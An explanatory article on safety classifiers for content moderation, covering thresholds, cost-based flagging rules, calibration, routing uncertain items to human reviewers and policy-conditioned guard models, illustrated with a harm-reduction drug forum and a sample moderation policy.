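# Safety classifiers developers can control, inspect and test

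## What safety classifiers do and what developers asked for

A safety classifier is a model that labels or scores content for breaches of a safety policy. The policy is a set of written rules, with definitions and exceptions, for which content to flag. The content can be a prompt to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, a forum post or an image. Safety classifiers are also called moderation classifiers, guard models or content filters. Large platforms rely heavily on them. *Automated Content Moderation* (Chowdhury, 2022) cites Facebook's own figure that automated tools, rather than user reports, identify 97% of what the company removes as hate speech. Developers of AI products also use classifiers alongside language models, because a model with safety training still sometimes produces text that breaks the rules.

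### The place of a classifier in a product

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) divides the uses of safety classifiers into online and offline. Online classifiers work while the product is running, as input filters or output filters. An input filter checks the user's prompt before the language model answers it, mainly to catch requests that break the developer's terms of use and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick the model into ignoring its safety training. An output filter checks the model's reply. Online classifiers have to be fast because the user is waiting.

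Developers run classifiers offline when no user is waiting for the result. They use them to remove abuse material or personal details from training data, find hostile prompts in user logs for a test set, and look for problems in logged replies. François and colleagues suggest a small guard model in production, such as the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, and a slower, stronger one offline, such as the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma. Using a different model for the logs helps because a classifier that missed something in production will miss it again on a second pass.

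Some companies use a fast model followed by a slower one in the live product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company runs small, fast classifiers, tuned to miss little, on content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and a slower reasoning model then reviews whatever they flag. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

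### From content to action

A single decision has four parts: content, score, threshold and action. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for its free moderation service, gives an example in which the content is one frame from a war film. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, and a higher score means more confidence that the image belongs there. The frame gets 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and less than 0.003 for every other category.

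The system flags any item that scores at or above a set threshold. OpenAI's service flags the frame for violence but not for graphic violence, where it scores 0.38, so the company's threshold for that category is evidently higher. The service also returns the raw scores, so developers can ignore its flags and set their own thresholds. A film archive might set its violence threshold at 0.9, which would let the frame pass, while a children's site might prefer 0.3.

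When a classifier flags an item, the developer decides whether to block it, send it to a human reviewer or take measures against the account behind it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) adds logging and escalation to the options for an input filter. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. One reason is that a reply refusing a dangerous request can still be flagged because it discusses the danger. If the product streams its reply as the model writes it, OpenAI's scores arrive only once the reply is complete, when the user may already have read most of it.

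### The main types

The oldest type in common use has a fixed taxonomy, a set list of harm categories that the model learned to recognise in training. People label thousands of examples under a policy, and the model is trained to match their labels. It isn't given the policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the flagged examples have in common. These classifiers are quick and cheap to run, but OpenAI points out that changing the policy means retraining them. OpenAI's moderation model is of this type, as is Perspective API, Google's service for scoring the toxicity of comments. Perspective API will shut down on December 31, 2026, with no direct help for users moving elsewhere, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

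Guard models built on language models came next, following a pattern set by Llama Guard in 2023. Its makers fine-tuned a general language model with seven billion parameters on safety data in six categories. The model takes a prompt containing the list of categories and the conversation, and outputs a verdict of safe or unsafe. *Opir* (2026) finds the same template across most of the current generation. Developers can change the categories to some extent by editing the list, but *Opir* notes that a new taxonomy requires either careful rewriting of the prompt or another round of training. *GLiGuard* (2026) likewise describes Llama Guard and its successors as classifying over predefined taxonomies.

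A policy-conditioned classifier takes the developer's policy as an input along with the content, so a new policy needs no retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, works this way and writes out its reasoning. Shieldstral, from August 2026, takes the policy as a yes-or-no question and returns only a score. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* motivates this approach by explaining that the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform.

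### A forum that one category does not fit

A forum for people who use drugs might be designed for harm reduction, the public health approach that tries to make drug use less dangerous without demanding that people stop. Its rules would allow safety advice, such as how to test a pill or respond to an overdose, but ban all offers to sell drugs. If the operator installed a general-purpose classifier with a single category for drugs, the classifier would flag the overdose advice along with the sales offers.

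The forum is invented, but its rules are based on real ones. *Which social media platforms facilitate monitoring the opioid crisis?* (Carpenter, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared the opioid policies of eleven platforms. All eleven ban sales. Bluelight and drugs-forum, two sites devoted to drug use and recovery, allow people to discuss their own recreational use, while Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn and Pinterest do not. A classifier that enforced Facebook's rule perfectly would therefore flag posts that Bluelight allows.

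Common taxonomies make the mix-up likely. NVIDIA's Aegis guard model has one category for controlled substances. The "illicit" category in OpenAI's service covers advice or instruction on committing illicit acts, which on a plain reading includes advice on taking an illegal drug with less risk. OpenAI's category for sexual content explicitly excludes sex education, but its definition of "illicit" has no similar exception for harm reduction.

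The people closest to this work believe that mistakes of this kind can lead to deaths. In *Critical Challenges in Content Moderation for People Who Use Drugs (PWUD)*, Wang, Clarke and colleagues (2025) interviewed moderators of drug forums on Reddit, one of which had over a million subscribers. They warn that automated systems can misread safety advice as promotion of drug use, so people who urgently need help with an overdose may not find it. AAP's *Tech giants slammed for censoring party drug alerts* describes a warning about strong MDMA and nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids more potent than fentanyl, that disappeared from social media three days before a major summer festival. The platform rejected an appeal. A harm-reduction worker told AAP that moderation systems did not seem able to pick out posts with a public health benefit, which is a plausible explanation but an outsider's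 guess.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the forum receives 1,000 posts in a week and 100 of them are offers to sell. A human moderator goes through all of them afterwards and compares the classifier's verdicts with the forum's own rules. (The numbers are made up.)

| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales offers (banned) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| All other posts (allowed) | 90 | 810 | 900 |
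| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags: 90 out of 900, or 10%. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it passes: 20 out of 100, or 20%. Recall is one minus the miss rate, here 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, and it comes to 80 out of 170, or about 47%, so more than half of what lands in the moderator's queue is innocent. (Precision also depends on how common sales offers are in the first place.)

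F1 squeezes precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.47 × 0.80 / (0.47 + 0.80) ≈ 0.59

The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. Plain accuracy is much easier to inflate. This classifier gets 890 of 1,000 posts right, or 89%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would get 90%.

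F1 counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. On this forum, a false alarm may hide an overdose warning, while a miss may leave a dealer's advertisement up for an hour. Chowdhury treats the choice between taking down too much and taking down too little as unavoidable for any platform, and operators cannot leave it to a formula. An overall false-alarm rate can also hide errors concentrated in one kind of post. If 150 of the 900 allowed posts contain safety advice and all 90 false alarms fall on them, the classifier flags 60% of the posts the forum exists to carry, even though its overall false-alarm rate is 10%.

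Every count in the table also depends on whose rules the moderator applied. Under Facebook's rules, many of those 90 false alarms might count as correct flags. Published scores depend on the publisher's definitions in the same way. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports 0.747 for "illicit" text and 0.950 for sexual text on a measure that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. Even a perfect score for "illicit" text would only show that the classifier matched OpenAI's definition, which differs from the forum's.

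### The Columbia Convening

Developers had been complaining about this sort of mismatch, and some of their complaints were written down in November 2024. On November 19, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics hosted the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety in San Francisco. More than 45 researchers and practitioners took part, and twelve of them had spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background document. Staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face contributed to the proceedings, published in June 2025, as did academics and critics of the industry from the AI Now Institute. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* names the French government's AI Action Summit as a co-sponsor of the convening.

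In the part of the proceedings on content filters, François and colleagues write that developers often struggle to find a classifier with the behaviour, speed and accuracy they need. As a first step towards a standard way of reporting, François and colleagues compare 20 filters in a table. It covers several sizes of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, research models such as WildGuard, and toolkits developers use to program their own checks.

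Of the 20 filters listed, 16 had open weights, so anyone could download and run them. Only four came with their training data: WildGuard, MD-Judge, Beaver-Dam-7B and the HarmBench classifier. Two, NeMo Guardrails and Guidance AI, could give a rationale for their verdicts, but they are programming toolkits rather than trained classifiers. Thirteen filters allowed customisation. WildGuard was the only one to offer both its training data and customisation, and none offered both training data and a rationale.

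These counts need some care. The customisation column holds only yes or no, so a yes could mean anything from a small adjustment to a whole new policy. The count of four for training data may be too low, because elsewhere in the proceedings there is an entry for a public Aegis dataset of about 11,000 annotated conversations, while the filter table credits the Aegis model with weights and documentation only. There is a stranger gap in the column for output format. Eighteen filters return text and two return a label. None has an entry for a score, although a threshold is no use without one. (With open weights a developer can often compute a score from the probabilities behind the verdict, but that is extra work.)

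François and colleagues describe several barriers to adoption. Developers lack practical guidance on which filter to use and how. Most filters are static, so they apply the policies they were trained on, which may differ from the developer's. Some were trained on isolated text but have to judge conversations. Guard models that accept a new taxonomy in the prompt still need extra testing, and there is little guidance for that either. There is also no open, standard way to evaluate filters across languages and types of content, so each developer has to run their own tests. The paper gives the example of Perspective API, which appears to block more content in German than in other languages. A developer could only learn this by testing it.

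The participants therefore wanted filters to cover more languages, as well as media such as speech and video. They also wanted control over filters through adjustable thresholds, custom policies and the ability to set exceptions. They said it was often unclear why a filter had blocked an input or output, and they wanted to know the reason. They also called for stronger evaluation.

Controllability here means that a developer can change what a classifier is meant to flag, and its verdicts change to match. Transparency means that a developer can find out what data and labels went into the classifier, which version is running, and why it flagged a particular item. Evaluation means measuring how often the classifier's verdicts depart from the developer's policy on content like the developer's own.

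The proceedings are only suggestive evidence of what developers want. They record the views of working groups. Nobody surveyed developers, so there is no figure for how many would use an adjustable threshold. The hosts had set out to advance safety through openness, and several participants worked for companies whose filters appear in the table. Because the participants build and use filters, the agenda is better evidence that the problems exist than of which ones are most common.

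Some support comes from people with no obvious stake in open-source AI. Wang and colleagues conclude from interviews with moderators of Reddit's drug forums that tools should lay out the competing considerations a moderator has to weigh, instead of sorting posts into two categories. They also want moderators to be able to instruct a tool with examples instead of programming low-level rules. Software makers have moved in the same direction since 2024. After the convening, Columbia and Mozilla launched ROOST, an initiative for open safety tools. ROOST then worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, which lets developers supply their own policy, such as one that distinguishes overdose advice from a sales offer.

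## Scores, thresholds and exceptions

A developer can change what a classifier flags without touching the model, by changing what the product does with the scores. Besides setting a threshold for each category, the developer can switch a category off. The drug forum might do this with its drugs category, to stop the classifier hiding overdose advice. (The moderators would then need some other way to find the sales offers.)

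Some classifiers sort items into severity levels instead, and the developer chooses the level at which action starts. Exceptions are separate from the classifier. An allow-list names items that pass whatever their score, such as posts by moderators or links to a drug-checking service. Anyone can read the list and see what it does, but it matches only surface features. If the forum let through every post containing "naloxone", the medicine that reverses an opioid overdose, a dealer could get an advertisement through just by adding the word. An exception for a trusted account is harder to abuse.

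### A dial and a switch

*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a guard model that lets each request specify the categories to check and a threshold between 0 and 1. A bank worried about data leaks and a creative-writing site that wants no filter on political content can therefore share one running copy of the model.

The score comes from the first token, or unit of text, that the model writes, which is either "safe" or "unsafe". Before choosing a token, a language model gives every candidate a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. OpenGuardrails turns the logits of the two candidates into a probability:

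p_unsafe = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

Wang and Li suggest presets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for the threshold on this probability, which they label low, medium and high. These labels are easy to confuse with the paper's sensitivity settings, which administrators also choose as low, medium or high. High sensitivity means acting on weaker signals, so it requires the low threshold. A developer who confuses the two scales will loosen the filter when trying to tighten it.

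Qwen3Guard gives developers a choice of two modes, whereas OpenGuardrails gives them an adjustable threshold. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the model labels each item safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode treats controversial items as unsafe, and loose mode treats them as safe. To find controversial examples for training, the team split its data in half, trained a severe model and a lenient model on each half, and ran both on the other half. It labeled an item controversial if the two models disagreed. The label therefore marks items that are borderline in the team's own data, but they may be clearly safe or unsafe under a developer's policy.

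The better mode depends on whose labels the developer wants to match. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts to a chatbot, the largest Qwen3Guard gets an F1 of 68.9 (out of 100) in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. Strict mode does better on the Aegis test set, with 91.4 against 76.0 in loose mode. The Qwen Team's headline average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode for each test set. A developer would need to label some of their own content before they could pick the better mode.

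Qwen3Guard can be tuned more finely than this. Wang and Li argue that it can't, because it writes its verdict as structured text and the first token carries no judgement. But the verdict comes a few tokens later, and Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, compute a probability from the logits at that point and set thresholds on it. The OpenGuardrails dial is more convenient, but there is little evidence on how well it works, because Wang and Li compare their model with other guards only on F1 and give no results for different thresholds or category lists. Wang is affiliated with OpenGuardrails, which sells custom training for the model.

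### Setting the threshold from costs

Presets like 0.3 and 0.7 are guesses about which mistakes matter more. If a developer can put even rough costs on the two kinds of mistake, the threshold follows from them. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, c_fa the cost of a false alarm and c_miss the cost of a miss. Flagging is a mistake only if the item is harmless, so it costs (1 − p) × c_fa on average. Passing the item costs p × c_miss on average. Flagging is cheaper when

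(1 − p) × c_fa < p × c_miss

and collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

flag when p > c_fa / (c_fa + c_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. If 100 posts each have a 0.1 probability of being harmful, flagging them all produces 90 false alarms on average, while passing them all produces 10 misses, which are as bad as 90 false alarms. The two choices are equally bad, so 0.1 is the break-even point.

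The drug forum might weigh false alarms against misses differently for different categories. For posts that encourage suicide, a threshold of 0.1 may be about right. For sales offers, a false alarm could instead be the worse mistake, because it may hide an overdose warning. If it is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.9. The common default of 0.5 is right only when the two mistakes are equally bad.

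### Posts that score alike

Moving a threshold changes where the cut falls in a ranked list of items, but not their order. Suppose a drugs classifier gives 0.74 to a post on how to test a pill and 0.71 to an offer to sell some. A threshold of 0.70 flags both posts, 0.72 flags only the safety advice, and 0.75 flags neither. No threshold flags only the offer, as a forum that allows safety advice but bans sales would need. An exception could do this, because it overrides the score for particular items, and so could a classifier that scores posts under a different policy.

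A harassment score usually reflects how confident the classifier is that an item is harassment, and is a poor measure of severity. An obvious but mild insult might score 0.98 and a veiled death threat 0.60. A site that raised its threshold to 0.90 to remove only the worst abuse would then remove the insult and leave the threat up.

Ding and colleagues measured how much this matters. They built a test set of 4,000 prompts and replies, which human annotators sorted into five tiers from benign to extreme, starting from a language model's suggestions. A strict rule counts everything above benign as harmful, while a loose rule counts only the top two tiers. Ding and colleagues used validation data to tune a separate threshold for each guard model under each rule. Even with these tuned thresholds, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell from 83.0 under the strict rule to 67.1 under the loose one, and WildGuard's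 fell from 78.8 to 59.2.

Part of that drop occurs because half of the items count as harmful under the strict rule but only a quarter do under the loose one. F1 falls as harmful items become rarer, even if the classifier's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. Comparing classifiers under the loose rule alone avoids this effect. Under that rule, FlexGuard, which Ding and colleagues trained to give a severity score from 0 to 100, reaches 78.3, compared with 67.1 for Qwen3Guard.

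WildGuard's results on replies show that tuning a threshold helps little when the classifier ranks items poorly. Its F1 was 66.67 under the strict rule and 54.55 under the middle one, exactly the scores a classifier would get by flagging every item. Tuning had apparently lowered the threshold to its minimum because no other setting did better. FlexGuard has an advantage, but its training scores came from a language model acting as judge. Before a correction step, the judge agreed with human annotators on about 70% of prompts and 63% of replies.

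### Calibration

The cost rule treats p as the true probability of harm, so it works only if the classifier is calibrated. About one in ten of the items that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.1 are harmful. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), an overconfident model fails silently on hard cases, and an underconfident one wastes expensive review on easy cases.

The standard measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. For each verdict, take the probability that the classifier gave to the answer it chose. (An item that passes with a score of 0.1 has a confidence of 0.9.) Sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right:

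ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 100 verdicts at 95% confidence and gets 80 right, then makes another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

ECE pools flagged and passed items, so an item flagged at 0.9 and an item passed at 0.1 land in the same bin, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. A low ECE is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that scores near a threshold of 0.1 are accurate.

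The simplest repair is temperature scaling. It converts the score p into log-odds, divides by a constant T (the temperature) and converts back:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

p' = sigmoid(z / T) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

A temperature T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. The developer fits T on labelled items by choosing the value that makes the true labels most probable.

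Temperature scaling changes no verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, because scores below 0.5 stay below it and scores above 0.5 stay above it. It can change verdicts at other thresholds. For example, a score of 0.05 has log-odds of ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ −2.94. With T = 3, dividing by T gives −0.98, and the sigmoid of that is about 0.27. The item still passes at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.1, it passed before scaling, but the classifier now flags it.

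At other thresholds the difference can be large. With T = 3, a raw score of 0.1 becomes about 0.32. A developer who sets the raw threshold at 0.1, intending to treat a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, in effect treats it as about twice as bad. To get the intended ratio, the developer would need to set the raw threshold at 0.0014.

A developer with plenty of labelled posts could skip temperature scaling and try thresholds on the raw scores until they find the one with the lowest total error, weighted by how serious each kind of error is. Temperature scaling keeps items in the same order, so a threshold on the raw scores can produce any split that a threshold on the scaled scores can. But with scaled scores, the developer can calculate a new threshold when the weights change, without another search.

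*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is an early audit of how well guard models' confidence matches their accuracy. It tested nine guards on twelve public benchmarks and found most of them overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with a confidence above 90%. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%. On prompts containing jailbreak attacks, it had an F1 of 92.8 but an ECE of 34.9%, so it classified them well while its confidence was badly off.

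Temperature scaling helped only a little in that audit. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, but MD-Judge's on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%, probably because Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on one small dataset, XSTest, and applied it to all the others. They also tried a method that needs no labels, which gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and corrects for any bias in its answer. This improved most guards on prompts but nearly tripled MD-Judge's ECE on replies.

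### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models and dedicated guards on the same items and measured both their mistakes and their calibration. The test draws about 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, including disguised harmful requests, insulting dialogue, implicit hate speech and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. About half of the items from each benchmark are harmful, because a test with only harmful items would reward a model that flags everything.

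Each item keeps the label from its original benchmark, converted to "flag" or "do not flag". As a check, two language models relabelled a sample, and their labels matched the converted ones well overall, though less closely on Aegis. Errors in benchmark labels affect every test of this kind. Hu tested six general-purpose models with one shared prompt and four guards in their own formats. All ten are fairly small open models, much weaker than the strongest available in 2026.

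The table gives Hu's results for the general-purpose models. The last two columns show the share of wrong verdicts when the model decides every item and when it decides only the half it is most confident about.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Fitted T | ECE before → after | Errors, all items | Errors, confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 5.9 | 0.125 → 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
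| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 6.2 | 0.169 → 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 8.1 | 0.194 → 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 5.7 | 0.198 → 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 2.7 | 0.125 → 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 9.0 | 0.368 → 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo missed 54% of the harmful ones. A developer who saw only their overall error rates would know that both perform poorly, but not which kind of error each tends to make. Llama and Mistral both flagged a harmless sentence in which someone described how hard and how freeing it was to come out to their parents. OLMo passed a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which is hostile but contains no slur.

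These error patterns depend on the prompt as well as the model. Hu's prompt offered "flag" as option A and "do not flag" as option B. When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. On a set of everyday moral judgements, OLMo went from missing 80% of the items it should have flagged to flagging 73% of those it should have passed. Rewording the instruction without changing the order had less effect, reversing the direction of error in only one of twelve cases. Anyone who writes a new prompt for a model in this table will have to measure its errors again.

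Hu concludes that the choice of model sets the balance between false alarms and misses, which is true at the fixed threshold of 0.5 used here. A higher threshold would also reduce Llama's false alarms, but the size of the reduction depends on how well its scores separate harmful items from harmless ones. Hu gives no error rates for other thresholds.

All six models were overconfident, with fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Recalibration reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, far more than in Liu and colleagues' audit, probably mainly because Hu fitted each temperature on one half of the pooled items and tested it on the other, similar half. Developers should therefore fit the temperature on content from their own product. Even then, it may become inaccurate when the content changes, and a temperature fitted on data that is half harmful will produce scores that overstate the risk where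 harm is rare.

Llama still had the largest calibration error after temperature scaling. Its confidence was very well calibrated on harmful items (an error of 0.03) but poorly calibrated on harmless ones (0.73). A single temperature can pull scores towards 0.5, but it couldn't correct Llama's error, which required shifting all the scores towards "safe".

The dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms. Their rates ran from 4% for ShieldGemma to 19% for the Aegis guard, against an average of 33% for the general-purpose models (Llama pulls that average up a good deal). They were also better calibrated on average. Their miss rates varied widely:

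| Guard | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% | 0.092 |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% | 0.076 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% | 0.178 |

ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of the items it misses fall outside that policy. The results for WildGuard and Aegis may be slightly too favorable, because each model's training data overlaps with one of the benchmarks. Without those two model-benchmark pairs, the guards' average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.13, still below the general-purpose models' 0.205.

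Hu also uses the costs of misses and false alarms to choose between models. OLMo has the lowest total cost of the general-purpose models when no more than 5% of content is harmful, because false alarms then account for most of the cost. But the model with the lowest cost isn't necessarily worth running. If 5% of content is harmful and a miss costs no more than a false alarm, flagging nothing would cost less than half as much as using OLMo.

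### Sending uncertain items to people

Besides having the classifier flag or pass an item, a developer can pay a person to review it. Let c_rev be the cost of a review, and assume the reviewer is always right. Review costs less than passing when p × c_miss exceeds c_rev, and less than flagging when (1 − p) × c_fa exceeds c_rev. If a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 9 and a review costs 0.45, the classifier should pass items below 0.05, flag those above 0.55 and send the rest to a person. If a review costs 0.9, the review band shrinks to a single point at 0.1, and review never saves money.

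A simpler policy is to send a fixed share of items to human reviewers, starting with those the classifier is least confident about. In Hu's test, sending half of them cut Gemma's error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4%, while sending a random half would have left it unchanged. OLMo's error rate fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because it was confident in many of its mistakes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports a larger gain with ResponseGuard, a small guard for text and images, whose error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

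Half is a lot of reviewing. On a forum with 1,000 posts a week, someone would have to read 500 of them. If Gemma passed on only the least confident fifth, its error rate on the remainder would be 12.6%. (The second look could also come from a larger model.)

Recalibrating with one temperature does not change any of these figures, because items keep the same order when ranked by confidence. The figures depend on whether the mistakes are among the items the guard is least confident about. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts the share of items that a guard gets wrong with a confidence above 90%, since those would never reach a reviewer. Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate guards in that comparison but had a high rate of confident errors.

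This scheme can also make a classifier look better than it is. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that a version of its model without a special calibration step had a high F1 on its automatic decisions, but only because it made far fewer of them and left the remaining items for review. Accuracy on automatic decisions therefore means little without the share of items decided automatically.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) asked whether routing saves money. They trained a small statistical model to predict when a language model's moderation verdict is wrong. Its inputs are the probabilities of the answer tokens, the language model's stated confidence, and whether it chose one of two "inconclusive" answers. One means that evidence is missing, and the other that the policy doesn't cover the case. The distinction is useful in itself, because items with missing evidence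 need an experienced reviewer, while items the policy doesn't cover need a clearer policy.

The cost of a review was set at about 64% of the cost of an error, so a review pays only if the verdict is more than 64% likely to be wrong. On a test set where GPT-4o-mini made 150 errors, trusting every verdict cost $127. Routing on raw token confidence sent 339 items to people and cost $138, more than with no review. With the trained predictor, people reviewed 148 items and the reported cost was $38.

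That last figure can't be the total cost, because 148 reviews alone would cost about $80 at these prices. The published formula leaves out the cost of caught errors and then subtracts it again. Subtracting it only once gives a total of roughly $123 for the trained predictor and $224 for raw confidence. The predictor is still much better than raw confidence, but its saving over no review shrinks to about $4. The saving is small because reviews are so expensive here, and a product with cheaper reviews or costlier errors would save more.

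### Classifiers that return no usable score

Some interfaces return a verdict without a score. François and colleagues note that Azure's interface and GPT-4 don't give developers probability scores. Hu left the calibration results for GPT-5.4-mini blank because its interface doesn't expose the probabilities of its answer tokens. Without scores, developers can still switch categories off or add exceptions, but they can't apply the cost rule or pick out the uncertain items.

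Other services return a score without guaranteeing that it is a probability, which is why Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their audit. A developer can still use such scores by testing thresholds on labelled posts, or by checking and correcting the scores' calibration first.

When the probabilities are hidden, developers can instead ask the model to rate its confidence. Hu had every model do this on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six general-purpose models, the ratings were better calibrated than the token probabilities but worse at identifying mistakes. The scale is also too coarse for a threshold like 0.03. Asking the same question five times and counting how often the answers agreed was generally even worse at identifying mistakes.

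Guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict can produce scores that are nearly all at one extreme or the other. Na found that 99.8% of the scores from one such guard, GuardReasoner-VL, were at 0 or 1. When Na limited its false-alarm rate to 1%, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

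## Customising a classifier with a written policy or with labelled examples

When a classifier scores safety advice higher than a sales offer, the developer has to change the scores themselves. This also changes the decision boundary, which separates the inputs the classifier flags from those it passes. The developer can either write down the rule and give it to a policy-conditioned classifier, or label some posts and train a classifier on them.

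### Writing the policy

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which ROOST helped to prepare, recommends four parts for a policy: instructions on what the model should return, definitions of key terms, criteria for what breaks the policy and what doesn't, and four to six short examples of both. The developer puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the post in the user message. The guide advises against words like "generally" and "usually" because they make false alarms more likely. Where two rules can conflict, the policy should state which takes precedence.

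For the drug forum, a short policy on sales might read:

> Instructions: Return 1 if the post breaks this policy and 0 if it does not.  
> Definitions: A drug is any controlled substance or medicine. Supplies are items that people use to take or test a drug. An offer is a statement that someone will sell, swap or give something away.  
> Breaks the policy (1): offers of drugs or supplies, requests to buy them, and contact details for a seller.  
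> Allowed (0): advice on doses, testing, overdose or withdrawal, accounts of the writer's own drug use, and warnings about dangerous batches.  
> Examples: "20 blues left, meet by the station" is 1. "Blue pills going round Leeds tested positive for nitazenes" is 0.

This draft has a flaw. Naloxone is a medicine and test strips are supplies, so it bans people from giving either away. The operator can fix that with one more line:

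> Exception: Offers of naloxone or test strips are allowed, unless the post also offers any other drug.

| Post | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Spare naloxone kit, free to anyone who needs it" | 1 | 0 |
| "Got a box of fentanyl test strips to give away" | 1 | 0 |
| "Ten pressed pills left, free naloxone with every order" | 1 | 1 |
| "How long do I wait before a second dose of naloxone?" | 0 | 0 |

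The exception should change the first two verdicts and leave the others alone. The third post would get past an allow-list that lets through anything containing "naloxone", but the written exception still catches it. (These are the verdicts that the wording requires. A real model may get some of them wrong.)

The policy is well under 200 words. OpenAI's early testing suggests that 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 words, works best, so there is room for more examples. The model can still give reasonable answers with policies of about 10,000 tokens. The developer also chooses whether the model answers with a bare 0 or 1, a verdict with the number of the broken rule, or a verdict with a sentence or two of reasons. According to the guide, asking for reasons makes the model work through the policy more carefully, but the guide gives no figures.

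### Same post, different labels

Any capable language model will accept a prompt like this one, but its verdicts may follow the common idea of a drug sale, with the policy having little effect. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a training method meant to prevent this. They trained a model on the same texts under many different policies, each time with the label that the policy required. An insult aimed at one group might have the label 1 under a policy that protects the group and 0 under a policy that doesn't. No fixed notion of hate speech fits both labels, so the model can only get both right by using the policy.

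The team covered seven kinds of harm, including drug sales. For each, they wrote a moderate policy and four variants ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some kinds of harm, they also made three to five small edits to each of those five policies, such as dropping one protected group, which produced roughly 15 to 25 policies from the original moderate one.

Contradictory labels are useful for training only if each policy gives one clear answer for each text. To check this, Chakrabarti and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus reword a policy without changing its meaning, then applied both wordings to the same texts with a GPT-4-based labelling tool. Where the labels differed, people looked at the text and clarified the policy. They repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. A forum operator could do the same by rewording the policy, running both versions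 on last week's posts, and reading the posts that get different verdicts.

The result, CoPE, is a version of Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that outputs a single token, 0 or 1. On the team's own test sets, it beat GPT-4o on hate speech, with an F1 of 91 against 87, and on harassment, with 73 against 30. GPT-4o caught only 17% of the harassment. The two tied at 88 on self-harm and at 84 on Ethos, a public hate speech dataset. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which have fixed taxonomies, scored 83 and 82 on Ethos.

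Ethos is probably a fairer test of CoPE than the team's own tests. Those used policies that CoPE hadn't seen in training, but they were variants from the same families as the training policies, and the labels came from the same process as the training labels. Chakrabarti and Willner also work for Zentropi, the company that sells CoPE.

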